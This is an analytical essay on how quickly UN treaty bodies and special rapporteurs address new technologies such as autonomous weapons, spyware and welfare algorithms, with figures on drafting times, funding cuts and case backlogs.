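Sarah Cleveland, the American member, proposed the basis of the compromise, which was that States should not develop or operate such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) reported that the Committee adopted an amended paragraph within days. The final text keeps this condition.

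This is a nearly circular test of whether a weapon is lawful, although it puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon. Members also removed "fully" from "fully autonomous" so that the paragraph would cover systems in which people make some of the decisions.

### Was consensus the bottleneck?

The search for consensus clearly weakened the paragraph on autonomous weapons, but it is harder to show that this search delayed the general comment. The decisive debate lasted an hour, and the Committee worked on the rest of the text while the sentence was in brackets.

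In July 2016 Shany reminded members of the Committee that adopting general comments by consensus required some flexibility from everyone, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016). At the adoption meeting in October 2018, the vice-chair, Ahmed Fathalla, declared the text adopted by consensus, then said that in his opinion its passage on abortion denied unborn children their right to life. Cleveland accused him of abusing his role as chair, while another member found the reaction unfair. Fathalla could have asked for a vote before the adoption but instead put his objection on the record.

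Governments could not delay the text either. Some asked the Committee to delete paragraphs on preventing war and on aggression because they thought these lay outside its mandate. The Committee kept both, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the Second Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2018).

The Human Rights Committee's drafting lag fell from 43 months for General Comment 36 to 21 for No. 37 and 16 for No. 38, while its majority voting rule stayed the same. The main changes after 2018 were in scope and scheduling. Shany told his colleagues that they should finish the next text within two years so that the same members would take part throughout. During the drafting of General Comment 36, the Committee's membership had changed and the co-rapporteur who had first pushed for the comment, Nigel Rodley, had died.

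Heyns argued for a text on article 21 of the Covenant, on peaceful assembly, that left out article 22. The Committee had already considered at least 70 complaints about article 21, so members had plenty of case law to draw on. The Committee finished the first reading in November 2019 and adopted the text on 23 July 2020 at an online session, according to the International Law Observer. The pandemic does not seem to have delayed adoption by more than a few months.

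The comparison is imperfect because General Comment 36, on the right to life, covers abortion, the death penalty and nuclear weapons, while General Comment 37 covers a narrower topic, peaceful assembly. A narrower topic takes less meeting time and also leaves less to disagree about, so we can't separate the two effects using these figures. But if the need for consensus alone added years to the Committee's drafting, General Comment 37 should have taken longer than it did.

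The same text takes a firmer position on autonomous weapons. In November 2019, members agreed that such systems were not yet available but that the text should deal with future developments and prohibit their use during assemblies, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019). Experts who had worried in 2018 about going beyond their case law were willing, a year later, to write a rule ahead of the technology. It helped that the question was narrow and that the rapporteur, Heyns, had been working on it since 2013.

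Lack of money also causes delays. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination was drafting a recommendation on reparations in 2025 when the UN cancelled its August session. The Committee adopted its first draft at an online meeting on 26 September instead, according to the UN human rights treaty bodies' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026). The cancellation probably delayed the draft by weeks rather than years. Several committees have since lost a week or more from their 2026 sessions, and with less time in Geneva they will have to cut back on some of their work.

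### Why privacy lost

For AI, the choice of topic matters more than any of this. On 30 October 2018, at the meeting where it adopted General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee discussed the topic of its next general comment. One candidate was article 17, on privacy, whose existing general comment dated from 1988. Shany suggested that the Committee could limit a new text to digital contexts.

Most members preferred assembly. Heyns said that the Committee did not yet have enough case law on digital privacy, and Andreas Zimmermann, a German member, thought that the subject required deep technical understanding. José Santos Pais, from Portugal, said that privacy issues were evolving so quickly that the Committee risked publishing a text that was already out of date. He also doubted that a general comment would stop governments from collecting foreigners' data.

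Mauro Politi, from Italy, answered that technology would keep advancing exponentially and that this should not stop the Committee from writing about any article. Shany agreed in principle but thought it inadvisable to take on such a difficult area if the Committee wanted to finish within two years. The two-year target sped up drafting, but it also made a text on technology less likely.

Politi's argument seems stronger. If a fast-moving subject is a reason to wait, there will never be a good time to write about it. Requiring case law first has a similar effect. Before the Committee has anything to codify, a new technology usually has to harm someone, that person has to go through the national courts, and a complaint has to reach Geneva. Applied strictly, this requirement would keep the Committee from addressing frontier AI until the models in question were obsolete.

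Other committees have not applied it strictly. The Committee on the Rights of the Child based General Comment 25 on state reports, its 2014 discussion day, other UN bodies' work and consultations with children, as well as case law. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination put its guidance on algorithmic profiling into a broader text on racial profiling by the police, much as the Human Rights Committee had covered autonomous weapons in a text on the right to life. This is probably the easiest way to get AI into a general comment, since nobody has to persuade the committee to write a separate one, but it depends on a committee member thinking of it. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted General Comment 27, on sustainable development, in September 2025 without mentioning AI.

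De Frouville suggested another option in 2018, a joint declaration on privacy and new technology with a second treaty body. It might well have been quicker than a general comment, but would probably have carried less weight with courts.

### Who does the drafting

Political scientists have reconstructed the history of two general comments by process tracing, which follows a decision step by step to find its causes. They used meeting minutes, archives and interviews with experts. Their main finding is that members who lacked time and expertise relied on outsiders, many of whom they already knew.

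One case is General Comment 15, on the right to water. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not mention water. The committee that monitors it met three times a year, usually for two to three weeks, and spent those sessions reviewing states. None of its members was a technical expert on water. The director of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) went to a member he had worked with before and proposed a general comment in time for the International Year of Freshwater in 2003. That member, a professor of international law, volunteered as rapporteur.

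A legal officer from the NGO then drafted the text with the rapporteur, partly at meetings in the NGO's offices. They brought in an official from the World Health Organization and a water and land specialist from a development agency who had never worked on human rights. The committee adopted the text in November 2002, after about a year of drafting.

The group worked fast partly because it was small. The committee did not publish the draft in advance and discussed the final version in public only once. It left out a right to sanitation because members did not think international law supported one well enough. Governments, including some that had never joined the Covenant, still accused the committee of overstepping its mandate. A committee could probably write a general comment on AI in a year this way, but it would give up much of the open consultation that is supposed to make such comments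 persuasive.

The other case is the Committee against Torture's General Comment 2. The United States and Israel had been trying to justify harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the Committee needed to say whether the ban on torture and other ill-treatment allowed exceptions. In November 2000 the Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Geneva NGO, offered to help with a general comment on the definition of torture, but the Committee did not follow up. After the September 2001 attacks, the Committee's chairman considered a general comment on counter-terrorism, and the Committee wrote to all member states that the ban held in all circumstances.

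In 2002 Felice Gaer, an American member of the Committee, opposed a text on the definition of torture because an earlier proposal had alarmed NGOs, which feared a weaker definition. The next year Fernando Mariño Menéndez, from Spain, wrote a draft and sent it to NGOs before consulting the Committee. His colleagues objected, and the NGOs disliked the content. The Committee set up working groups in 2004, but the official records show no further activity until 2006, when Gaer presented a new draft she had written with outside experts on law and gender. The Committee completed the text in November 2007.

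The four years in the table include about two with no recorded activity. Once the Committee had a draft that its members and the NGOs could support, it finished in less than two years.

The study treats the failed attempts as evidence that a committee needs productive relations with outsiders. That is plausible, but the members also disagreed about whether to write a general comment and on what subject, and those with a common-law background were more sceptical. Of the seven, this is the best example of disagreement causing delay, most of it before the Committee had an agreed draft. The study covers only two texts, both successful and influential, so it can't show how often outsiders help with a draft that is never adopted.

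Later texts fit the same pattern. For General Comment 25, Jaffé credited the 5Rights Foundation, a British organisation that campaigns for children online, and a group of outside experts. One of them, Gerison Lansdown, had already helped prepare several of the Committee's general comments. The consultation was far wider than the one on water. Workshops gathered the views of 709 children in 28 countries, and the August 2020 draft attracted 142 submissions, according to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General Comment on children's rights in relation to the digital environment*. The Committee adopted the final version six months later. Child Rights Connect, a network of children's organisations, found several of its suggestions in it, including a new reference to "child-led groups" among those governments should involve in making policy.

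That was quick for 142 submissions. The slower part was the 17 months between the concept note and the draft, when the experts wrote the text and consulted the children. Help with reading submissions can also matter. Steegstra described how, for General Comment 37, a law clinic at the University of British Columbia analysed dozens of submissions paragraph by paragraph for the Canadian member Marcia Kran.

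A general comment on frontier AI would need the same kind of help, but it would be harder to find because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that governments would have to regulate, whereas water engineers and children's charities had little to lose from a strong text. Committees also don't always make clear who has influenced them. In April 2018 a member of the Human Rights Committee asked whether anonymous contributors should be able to propose far-reaching changes. Shany answered that some organisations had to stay confidential and that members could see the information about them.

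### Texts that nobody finished

The table covers seven general comments, a small sample given that treaty bodies had adopted 172 by 2020, and it leans towards texts that are famous or concern technology. A more serious problem is that it includes only adopted texts. It leaves out drafts that are still unfinished, so it may understate how long drafting takes.

Abandoned drafts leave few records. The failed proposals in the Committee against Torture are known because it eventually adopted a text and researchers went back through its minutes. The United Nations noted in its 2015 comparison that some committees do not discuss the adoption of a general comment in public. Ideas that a member raises informally with colleagues and then drops do not appear in any summary record.

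Privacy is an abandoned topic for which a record does exist. The Human Rights Committee seriously considered it before choosing the right to life in 2015, and passed it over again in 2018. The Committee's 1988 text on privacy has gone 38 years without an update. Because a table of adopted texts can't include that wait, the typical delay for a technology topic is probably longer than the six years and 23 months found for finished texts.

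### What 23 months means for AI

General Comment 25 took 23 months from concept note to adoption, which is also the median for the seven texts. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If that growth continued, a committee that started today and also took 23 months would finish when the chips sold each quarter had about 5.9 times (2^(23/9)) as much computing power as those sold when it began.

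Other measures give very different results. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. Over 23 months, the length would grow about 10-fold at the slower rate and 54-fold at the faster one.

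In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that means a doubling every two months, 23 months gives a factor of about 2,900. This calculation mainly shows how sensitive the result is to the doubling time. It is not a forecast, since it extends one company's recent pace over almost two years.

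None of these numbers measures how outdated a text is. Chip sales are an input to AI, and task length mostly reflects well-defined work such as programming, so neither is a good measure of how AI systems affect people's rights. Epoch's growth rate starts in 2024, so it does not cover the years when the Committee on the Rights of the Child was drafting.

The wording of a general comment matters most. The 2020 draft of General Comment 25 recommended that governments ban companies from targeting children commercially on the basis of a digital record of their characteristics. A regulator could apply that to a chatbot today as easily as to a video site in 2021, although the two use vastly different amounts of computing power. A fairer test would be to check, for each recommendation, whether a government could still apply it to current systems and which new harms it doesn't cover.

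## Workload and funding figures: how much these bodies can handle

Treaty bodies can adopt documents only when they meet, and for the past two years the UN has cancelled about 40% of their scheduled meeting time because it is short of cash. The committees have lost many state reviews as a result. The effect on general comments looks much smaller, and some of those were slow even when the committees had their full meeting time.

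### Two years of cancelled sessions

ISHR reported that six treaty bodies lost one of their three annual sessions in 2025, which postponed at least 35 state reviews. The Human Rights Committee had to move its October session to March 2026. Nothing like this had happened to the Committee before, according to the United Nations record of its July 2025 meeting.

Reviews fell by less than meeting time did. ISHR's *185 civil society organisations call on States* (2026) summarises the organisations' joint statement, which put the drop in reviews in 2025 at roughly 30%. Committees probably protected the reviews by moving other work online. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), one chair complained that members with day jobs gave up unpaid time to prepare documents online, only to learn that adoption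 had to wait for the next formal session.

The cuts continued in 2026, when the UN cancelled about 40% of the treaty bodies' scheduled meeting time, postponing 51 state reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints, according to ISHR's *Treaty bodies sound the alarm* (2026). The Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year running. The Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women lost more than a third of its time and questioned only eight states. The Committee on the Rights of the Child held 15 reviews, down from 24 in 2024.

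Uncertainty about whether sessions will go ahead also disrupts planning. In March 2026 the Human Rights Committee named the four states it planned to review at its next session, but only "pending confirmation" from OHCHR, UN Geneva reported. Campaigners and governments need months to prepare for a review, so the uncertainty may weaken even the sessions that do take place.

The treaty bodies depend almost entirely on the UN's regular budget, which member states pay for through compulsory contributions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) names the United States and China as the states most responsible for the shortage of funds. The UN restricted hiring from July 2023. The General Assembly approved extra posts for the treaty bodies in 2024, but by September OHCHR had not been able to fill any of them, according to the United Nations'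 *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (2024).

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly amended a longstanding financial rule to ease the UN's funding crisis. This was probably the rule Secretary-General António Guterres had complained about, which required the UN to credit states for unspent budget money even if it had never received the cash. Severe funding problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). The change did little for the treaty bodies in 2026. Two weeks before the vote, their secretariat expected them to lose 43% of the year's meetings, and in the autumn the chairs still put the loss at about 40%.

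### How long the queues are

The table compares figures from before the worst of the cash crisis with the latest ones. The 2015 totals for pending reports and complaints are estimates, calculated from the largest committees' shares of each queue.

| | 2015 | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reports waiting for review | about 255 | 373 | 316 (June 2025) |
| State reviews completed in the year | 173 | 139 | 86 (2026, expected) |
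| Years needed to clear the reports at that rate | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Registered complaints waiting | about 770 | 1,913 | 1,604 (January 2026) |
| New complaints registered in the year | 307 | 408 | 306 (2025) |

The 2015 column comes from the United Nations' *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (2016), and the 2023 column from the 2024 edition of the same report. The June 2025 count of state reports comes from the High Commissioner's annual report (United Nations, 2025), and the latest complaint figures come from *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026), a UN newsletter.

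The queue of state reports has become shorter since 2023, but it would take longer to clear because the committees review far fewer states. The treaty body chairs estimated almost four years, up from two in 2023. The Secretary-General calculated 2.74 years for the end of 2023. The chairs' two-year figure seems to be an average across committees, so the wait has probably grown by about 40% rather than doubled.

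The queue is shorter partly because governments are sending fewer reports. The committees received about 116 a year in 2020–2023, down from 135 in 2018–2021. At the chairs' June 2026 meeting, a secretariat official asked why a government would submit a report if it knew the committee would take four or five years to get to it.

The interval between reviews matters more for AI than the length of the queue. The treaty body chairs warned in November 2026 that the interval could reach 14 years. In June the secretariat had estimated 18 to 22 years for several committees if they kept to two sessions a year. By a rough calculation, 86 reviews a year would take about 16 years to cover the 1,404 ratifications the nine treaties had at the end of 2023. The chairs want an eight-year cycle.

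The Human Rights Committee last examined the United States in October 2023. If the next review came 14 years later, it would be in 2037. Between reviews, the Committee can ask for follow-up information, but only on a few of its recommendations.

These figures count meetings and documents, so a review in which the committee spent an hour on police face recognition counts the same as one in which it never raised the subject. A lost review matters only to the extent that reviews affect what governments do.

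### Complaints wait for staff

In January 2026, 1,604 complaints were pending, not counting another 616 that staff had screened but not yet fully analysed or registered. The total has fallen since 2023, but the number ready for a decision has risen from 685 to 845.

The UN's most quoted figure on delay, 6.64 years, is the time needed to clear the whole queue at the 2022–2023 rate of 288 decisions a year if no new complaints arrive, not the average time to a decision. Dividing the 1,604 pending complaints by the 306 registered in 2025 gives a rough estimate of that average, about five years from registration. This estimate is valid only if the queue stays about the same length, and it covers both complaints that committees reject on procedural grounds and those that need a full decision.

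Complaints are held up mainly by a shortage of staff. Lawyers in the secretariat prepare the draft decisions, and each complaint takes about three weeks of professional time. In 2016 the Secretary-General calculated that a week of meetings on complaints needed 70 weeks of professional staff work, compared with 15 for a week of state reviews. In 2022 and 2023 the committees could not use even the 26 weeks planned for complaints, because there were too few staff to write the drafts. Restoring the cancelled sessions without hiring more lawyers would therefore do little for complainants.

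The Human Rights Committee has shown that a committee can still close cases quickly, though mostly without deciding the merits. In March 2024 it had 1,341 cases waiting and adopted a strategy to reduce the backlog and the time between registration and decision (UN Geneva, 2024). It decided 445 complaints that year, up from 143 in 2023. The CCPR Centre found that 237 of these were findings of inadmissibility and only 134 were decisions on the merits.

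Dismissing a complaint as inadmissible shortens the queue as much as finding that a government broke the Covenant, but it adds much less to the case law. The figures also don't measure how well the Committee reasoned the 134 merits decisions or whether governments complied with them.

The wait for case law is a particular problem for AI, since the Committee has already passed over digital privacy partly because there was too little case law. Complaints take about five years, so one registered today about an AI system would be decided around 2031.

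### Fewer reports in New York

Special rapporteurs can publish faster than any committee, but they depend on the same budget. Financial constraints limited each mandate to one country visit in 2025. Their reports to the General Assembly are also shrinking.

Many rapporteurs write two reports a year, one for the Human Rights Council in Geneva and another for the Third Committee, the General Assembly's human rights committee in New York. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution meant to make the Third Committee's workload manageable. The roadmap that followed would cut the mandates reporting to each session by an indicative 3 to 5 a year, or about 9 to 15 reports over three sessions, according to ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026). The Assembly never formally adopted the roadmap, but reductions began in 2026.

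A rapporteur who loses the New York slot can still publish through the Council, which has 47 members, but can no longer write a second report on a different theme and present it in person to all 193 UN members. ISHR also found that each reduction in reporting cuts the mandate's regular budget funding, which pays for research and staff support for its other work. Diplomats in New York, who negotiate the UN's wider resolutions on technology, would hear less from the experts who follow its effects on rights.

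Cutting the report of a rapporteur who works on surveillance or free expression would weaken the UN's work on AI more than cutting a report on most other subjects. An indicative number of mandates does not show which ones would lose their slots, and civil society groups have asked for a case-by-case assessment.

### The United States stays away

In November 2026 the United States refused to attend its Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments question each UN member about its whole human rights record. Washington argued that taking part would imply support for the Human Rights Council, under which the review takes place, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026). The review is now due in January.

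More money would not have prevented the United States' absence from the Universal Periodic Review. That absence matters more for frontier AI than a typical state's would, because most of the leading developers are American and the review is the only UN procedure that examines both the United States and China on all human rights.

The United States objected to the Council, so its objection does not necessarily extend to the treaty bodies, and it still has a duty to report to the Human Rights Committee. But the refusal makes the cuts in New York look worse, because rapporteurs still present their findings to the General Assembly, where the United States still has a seat.

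### What full funding would fix

In 2014 the General Assembly decided to expand the treaty bodies' meeting time, and from 2015 they had 20.6 more weeks a year and the staff to support them. According to the secretariat, 2015 to 2017 were the only years in which the committees met for all the time they were entitled to. From 2018 the Assembly kept approving meeting time without the matching staff.

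The committees adopted 173 sets of concluding observations in 2015, 26% more than in 2013, and final decisions on complaints rose by almost 58%, to 183. The backlog of state reports fell by 15% in those two years. But the backlog of complaints grew by 31%, and by 90% at the Human Rights Committee, because victims and their lawyers were filing so many more. Full funding would probably restore the lost reviews within a year or two. It would also help with complaints, but the 2015 increase was not enough to keep up with them.

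The pandemic also added to the backlog. Committees suspended or postponed sessions between March 2020 and September 2021, according to a 2024 UN draft resolution, and 441 state reports were awaiting review at the end of 2021. The committees had cut that number to 373 by the end of 2023, so the backlog was shrinking when the cash crisis worsened.

Even if the present budget were paid in full, it would not cover the eight-year review cycle that the committees' chairs want. The nine committees that review states would need 117.7 weeks of meetings a year. The General Assembly's formula entitled them to 95.9 weeks a year from 2024, and OHCHR could support only 88.27 in 2023. The formula adds to the shortfall because it bases future meeting time on how many reports states have recently submitted. When states submit fewer reports, the committees lose time, and their entitlement falls to 90.75 weeks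 a year for 2026 and 2027.

Late reporting would also continue. In January 2016, with the extra money in place, only 25 of 197 states (13%) were up to date with their reports. By the end of 2023, 27% were up to date, but some reports were more than 25 years overdue, according to ISHR. A committee can review a state that has not sent a report, though in 2024 and 2025 only one committee did so. If every government reported on time, the backlog would be much longer.

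The argument that funding limits the committees' work is weakest for general comments. The formula gives each committee two weeks a year for everything other than state reports and complaints, including inquiries and general comments, and this allowance does not grow when a new technology appears. But the Human Rights Committee wrote much of General Comment 36 in the well-funded years from 2015 to 2017, and it finished the narrower General Comment 38 in little more than a third of the time, despite losing sessions in two successive years. This doesn't show that money is irrelevant, but it suggests that a committee can protect a text it wants to finish from the cuts, probably at the expense of reviews and complaints.

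Other committees also kept drafting general comments, including the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, according to ISHR. The committees' chairs had agreed in 2025 that consultations on them could be held in writing or at informal online meetings, which need fewer interpreters and conference rooms.

More money might do more for the agenda lag. A committee with enough staff could work on two texts at once, and the Human Rights Committee might not have had to choose between privacy and peaceful assembly in 2018. A larger budget could also meet some of the objections members raised then to choosing privacy, by paying for technical advisers and speeding up complaints. Members would still worry that the technology will have moved on by the time they finish, and would still draft unpaid in their spare time.

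## Case histories: special rapporteurs who reported early, and what followed

A special rapporteur can publish a warning about a new technology years before a committee agrees to write about it, but getting governments to act is much harder. Christof Heyns on autonomous weapons, David Kaye on spyware and Philip Alston on automated welfare systems all reported early by UN standards, and at least part of what each wanted later happened. Their reports seem to have contributed to those results to very different degrees.

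### Autonomous weapons: six months for a report, thirteen years of talks

Heyns, a South African law professor, was the Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. His report on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves is dated 9 April 2013. New York University's law school hosted an expert consultation for it in October 2012, and the European University Institute hosted another in February 2013. If work began with the October meeting, the report took about six months. Heyns thanked four assistants, as well as academics in New York who had prepared background materials, so the speed owed a good deal to outside help.

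He asked every government to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of these weapons, among other activities, until states had agreed on a framework for them. He also wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of specialists in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy, and the panel to publish a report within a year.

Heyns hurried because of Collingridge's dilemma, and he cited Collingridge's book. Governments able to build such weapons said they had no plans to use them. He pointed out that armed forces had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had dropped their objections to arming them once doing so offered an advantage. He thought the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, but that whoever wanted to deploy them should have to prove it.

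The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, counted two dozen states that spoke, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments had never before given their views on the subject in a multilateral forum. Pakistan supported a ban, while Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium. Only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban, and nobody opposed further discussion.

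Brazil and France suggested continuing the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold an expert meeting, which took place in May 2014 and in practice replaced the panel Heyns had asked for. A formal group of governmental experts began work in 2017. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) also traces the talks from the Human Rights Council to the weapons convention.

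Moving the issue from the Council to the weapons convention meant that a single government could block a decision, whereas the Council can pass a resolution by majority vote. But the move also brought in diplomats and military lawyers from the countries most likely to build the weapons, who could easily have ignored a panel of human rights experts. Staying in the Council might have produced nothing better than a resolution that the main military powers voted against.

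The convention also deals with armed conflict, not policing. In April 2015 Heyns told its members that police use of autonomous weapons would "fall through the cracks" unless the Council took it up, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which collects the rapporteurs' texts. In remarks quoted in ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, he said he might have underestimated how soon such weapons would reach the police. He later closed part of the gap on policing as rapporteur for General Comment 37, which covers the policing of assemblies.

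By 2015 his position had also hardened. He told the diplomats that he had proposed a moratorium partly to give them, and himself, time to decide. He now wanted a ban on weapons without "meaningful human control", even if they were more accurate than soldiers and saved lives. He argued that a machine that picks its own targets treats people as objects, which violates their dignity even if they are legitimate targets. He did not object to automation that people control, and gave the example of police snipers whose rifles are linked by a computer that fires only when all of them have a clear shot at the hostage takers.

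### The result in November 2026

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons.

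Most participating governments disagreed with the few powerful ones that opposed a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Before the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued that the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The experts had a text to work from, so the main obstacle was the opposition of those few governments, because decisions required consensus.

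The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to be under way by 2026.

Heyns wrote his report in about six months. Governments then took almost thirteen and a half years to agree to draft a text, and they have left its legal status open. If the expert group finishes on schedule, the text will appear fifteen years after his report. If it is a binding protocol, states would still have to ratify it.

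Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, although armies have not deployed them widely, ABC News reported. In August the UN and the Red Cross warned that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that the rules had fallen further behind, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

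Heyns was not the first to raise the alarm about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in November 2012, the same month the US Department of Defense issued a directive restricting them, which Heyns praised as a form of moratorium. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London days before the UN put his report online, and its members had given him input while he was writing it. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group, though Heyns did much to spread it among diplomats.

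The campaigners could not put the subject before governments at a UN meeting by themselves. The Council automatically debates a rapporteur's report, and this one prompted the suggestion that moved the talks to the weapons convention. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* credits the rapporteurs with putting the issue "squarely on the UN agenda". It is a collection of their own work, so it is hardly neutral, but the sequence of dates supports the claim. My best reading of the record is that Heyns brought the talks forward by a year or more and had little influence on how they ended.

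### The same warning in 2010

Alston, Heyns's predecessor, raised robotic weapons in an August 2010 report to the General Assembly. He asked the Secretary-General to convene military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers to advise on the subject, including whether a machine should ever make the whole decision to kill. The Express Tribune reported that Heyns, who had just taken over the mandate, presented the proposal to a UN committee.

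Very little followed, and Heyns had to repeat the request in 2013. Wareham wrote that until then no UN body had reviewed what growing autonomy in weapons would mean.

Alston had more or less predicted this. His report said that human rights work suffered from a "catch-up mentality" and considered new approaches only after the old ones had plainly failed. Information about military robots stayed inside research establishments, he wrote, and few human rights experts had the training to understand it. Floods, massacres and gang killings looked far more urgent than a technology that sounded like science fiction. He also noted that rich countries were developing the technology while poorer ones would suffer many of the consequences.

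The two reports are useful to compare because they came from the same mandate within three years of each other and contain similar recommendations. Alston gave robots 28 paragraphs in a report that also covered the highly contentious subject of American drone strikes. Heyns made robots the subject of his whole report and gave them 83 paragraphs. The bigger difference was probably that by 2013 an organised campaign had formed outside the UN. It wrote to foreign ministries, briefed diplomats from 13 countries in April and held a side event two days before the debate. The campaign doesn't explain everything, because the technology had also advanced and the United States had published a policy for others to react to. Still, governments seem to find it easy to ignore an early report when nobody is ready to use it.

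### Spyware: the scandal did most of the work

David Kaye, an American law professor, was special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020. His May 2019 report covered private companies that sell governments spyware, which can break into phones and computers, copy messages and photographs, and switch on a microphone without the owner noticing. Kaye called for an immediate moratorium on its sale, transfer and use until governments had safeguards that complied with human rights law. He also wanted states to examine the human rights risks before licensing any export.

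Kaye was early compared with governments, but not with researchers. Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, had exposed a 2016 attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates, with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2018 Citizen Lab reported suspected Pegasus infections in 45 countries. Two weeks before Kaye's report came out, WhatsApp disclosed that attackers had used a flaw in its calling feature to install spyware.

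For the next two years governments largely ignored the call for a moratorium. In July 2021 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and a consortium of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. The journalists believed NSO's clients had selected the numbers as possible targets. A number on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, but Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus on some of the phones it examined. The following month a group of UN experts repeated the call for a moratorium.

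The first major American measure came in November 2021, 29 months after Kaye's report. The Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on a trade blacklist, so American companies needed a licence to supply them. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that posed security risks to the United States or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. Britain and France began a diplomatic process on the spyware market in 2024, which led to a voluntary code of practice for states in 2025.

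Kaye's report probably contributed little to the American measures, which followed the journalists' revelations and the discovery of spyware on US officials' phones, which made it a matter of national security. The European Union did not need the report to tighten its export rules for surveillance technology in May 2021, because the European Commission had proposed the change in 2016. Events would probably have unfolded in much the same way without Kaye's report, but probably not without the Pegasus Project.

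Still, the report gave campaigners and later UN experts a specific demand to repeat when the scandal broke. In 2022 Costa Rica became the first government to endorse a moratorium. The larger exporters and buyers preferred to regulate the trade, which lets them keep using spyware. In 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency revived a suspended contract with Paragon, another spyware company.

The proposal was public throughout, and governments acted on it when they learned that they were potential targets themselves, so the delay had little to do with drafting. That is a depressing way to get a human rights recommendation adopted, and a rapporteur can't plan for it.

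### SyRI: a court that could act alone

In October 2019 Alston, by then special rapporteur on extreme poverty, presented a report to the General Assembly on what he called digital welfare states, in which governments use data and algorithms to decide who gets benefits and to look for fraud. He argued that many governments were using the technology to cut spending and police the poor, and were leaving large technology companies almost free of human rights obligations.

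The Dutch system SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, was a good example of his concern. It combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and debt to flag people who seemed likely to commit fraud. The authorities used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not publish the risk model or tell people that it had flagged them.

A coalition of civil society organisations and two well-known writers had sued the Dutch state in March 2018. Alston sent the court a written submission as an outside expert in September 2019. He argued that the system singled out poor areas and treated their residents as suspects.

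On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The judges mentioned Alston's concern about discrimination, but they could not tell whether SyRI had discriminated because they did not have the risk model. The government did not appeal.

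Alston deserves less credit for the judgment than its timing suggests. It came four months after his submission, apparently the fastest result of the three cases, but the claimants had been preparing for well over a year before he joined them, and the Dutch data protection authority had criticised the scheme while it was still a proposal. The court relied on a binding European treaty, not on his report. His submission probably made the discrimination argument more prominent and certainly brought the case international attention, but the claimants might well have won without him.

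The case also moved quickly because no other government had to agree. Dutch judges have unusually strong powers to enforce treaties. Their constitution forbids them to review acts of parliament against the constitution itself, but requires them to set aside laws that conflict with binding treaty provisions. In a country whose courts can't do this, a claimant would need to persuade the legislature. Even in the Netherlands, the lawsuit took almost two years, about as long as a committee typically spends drafting a general comment.

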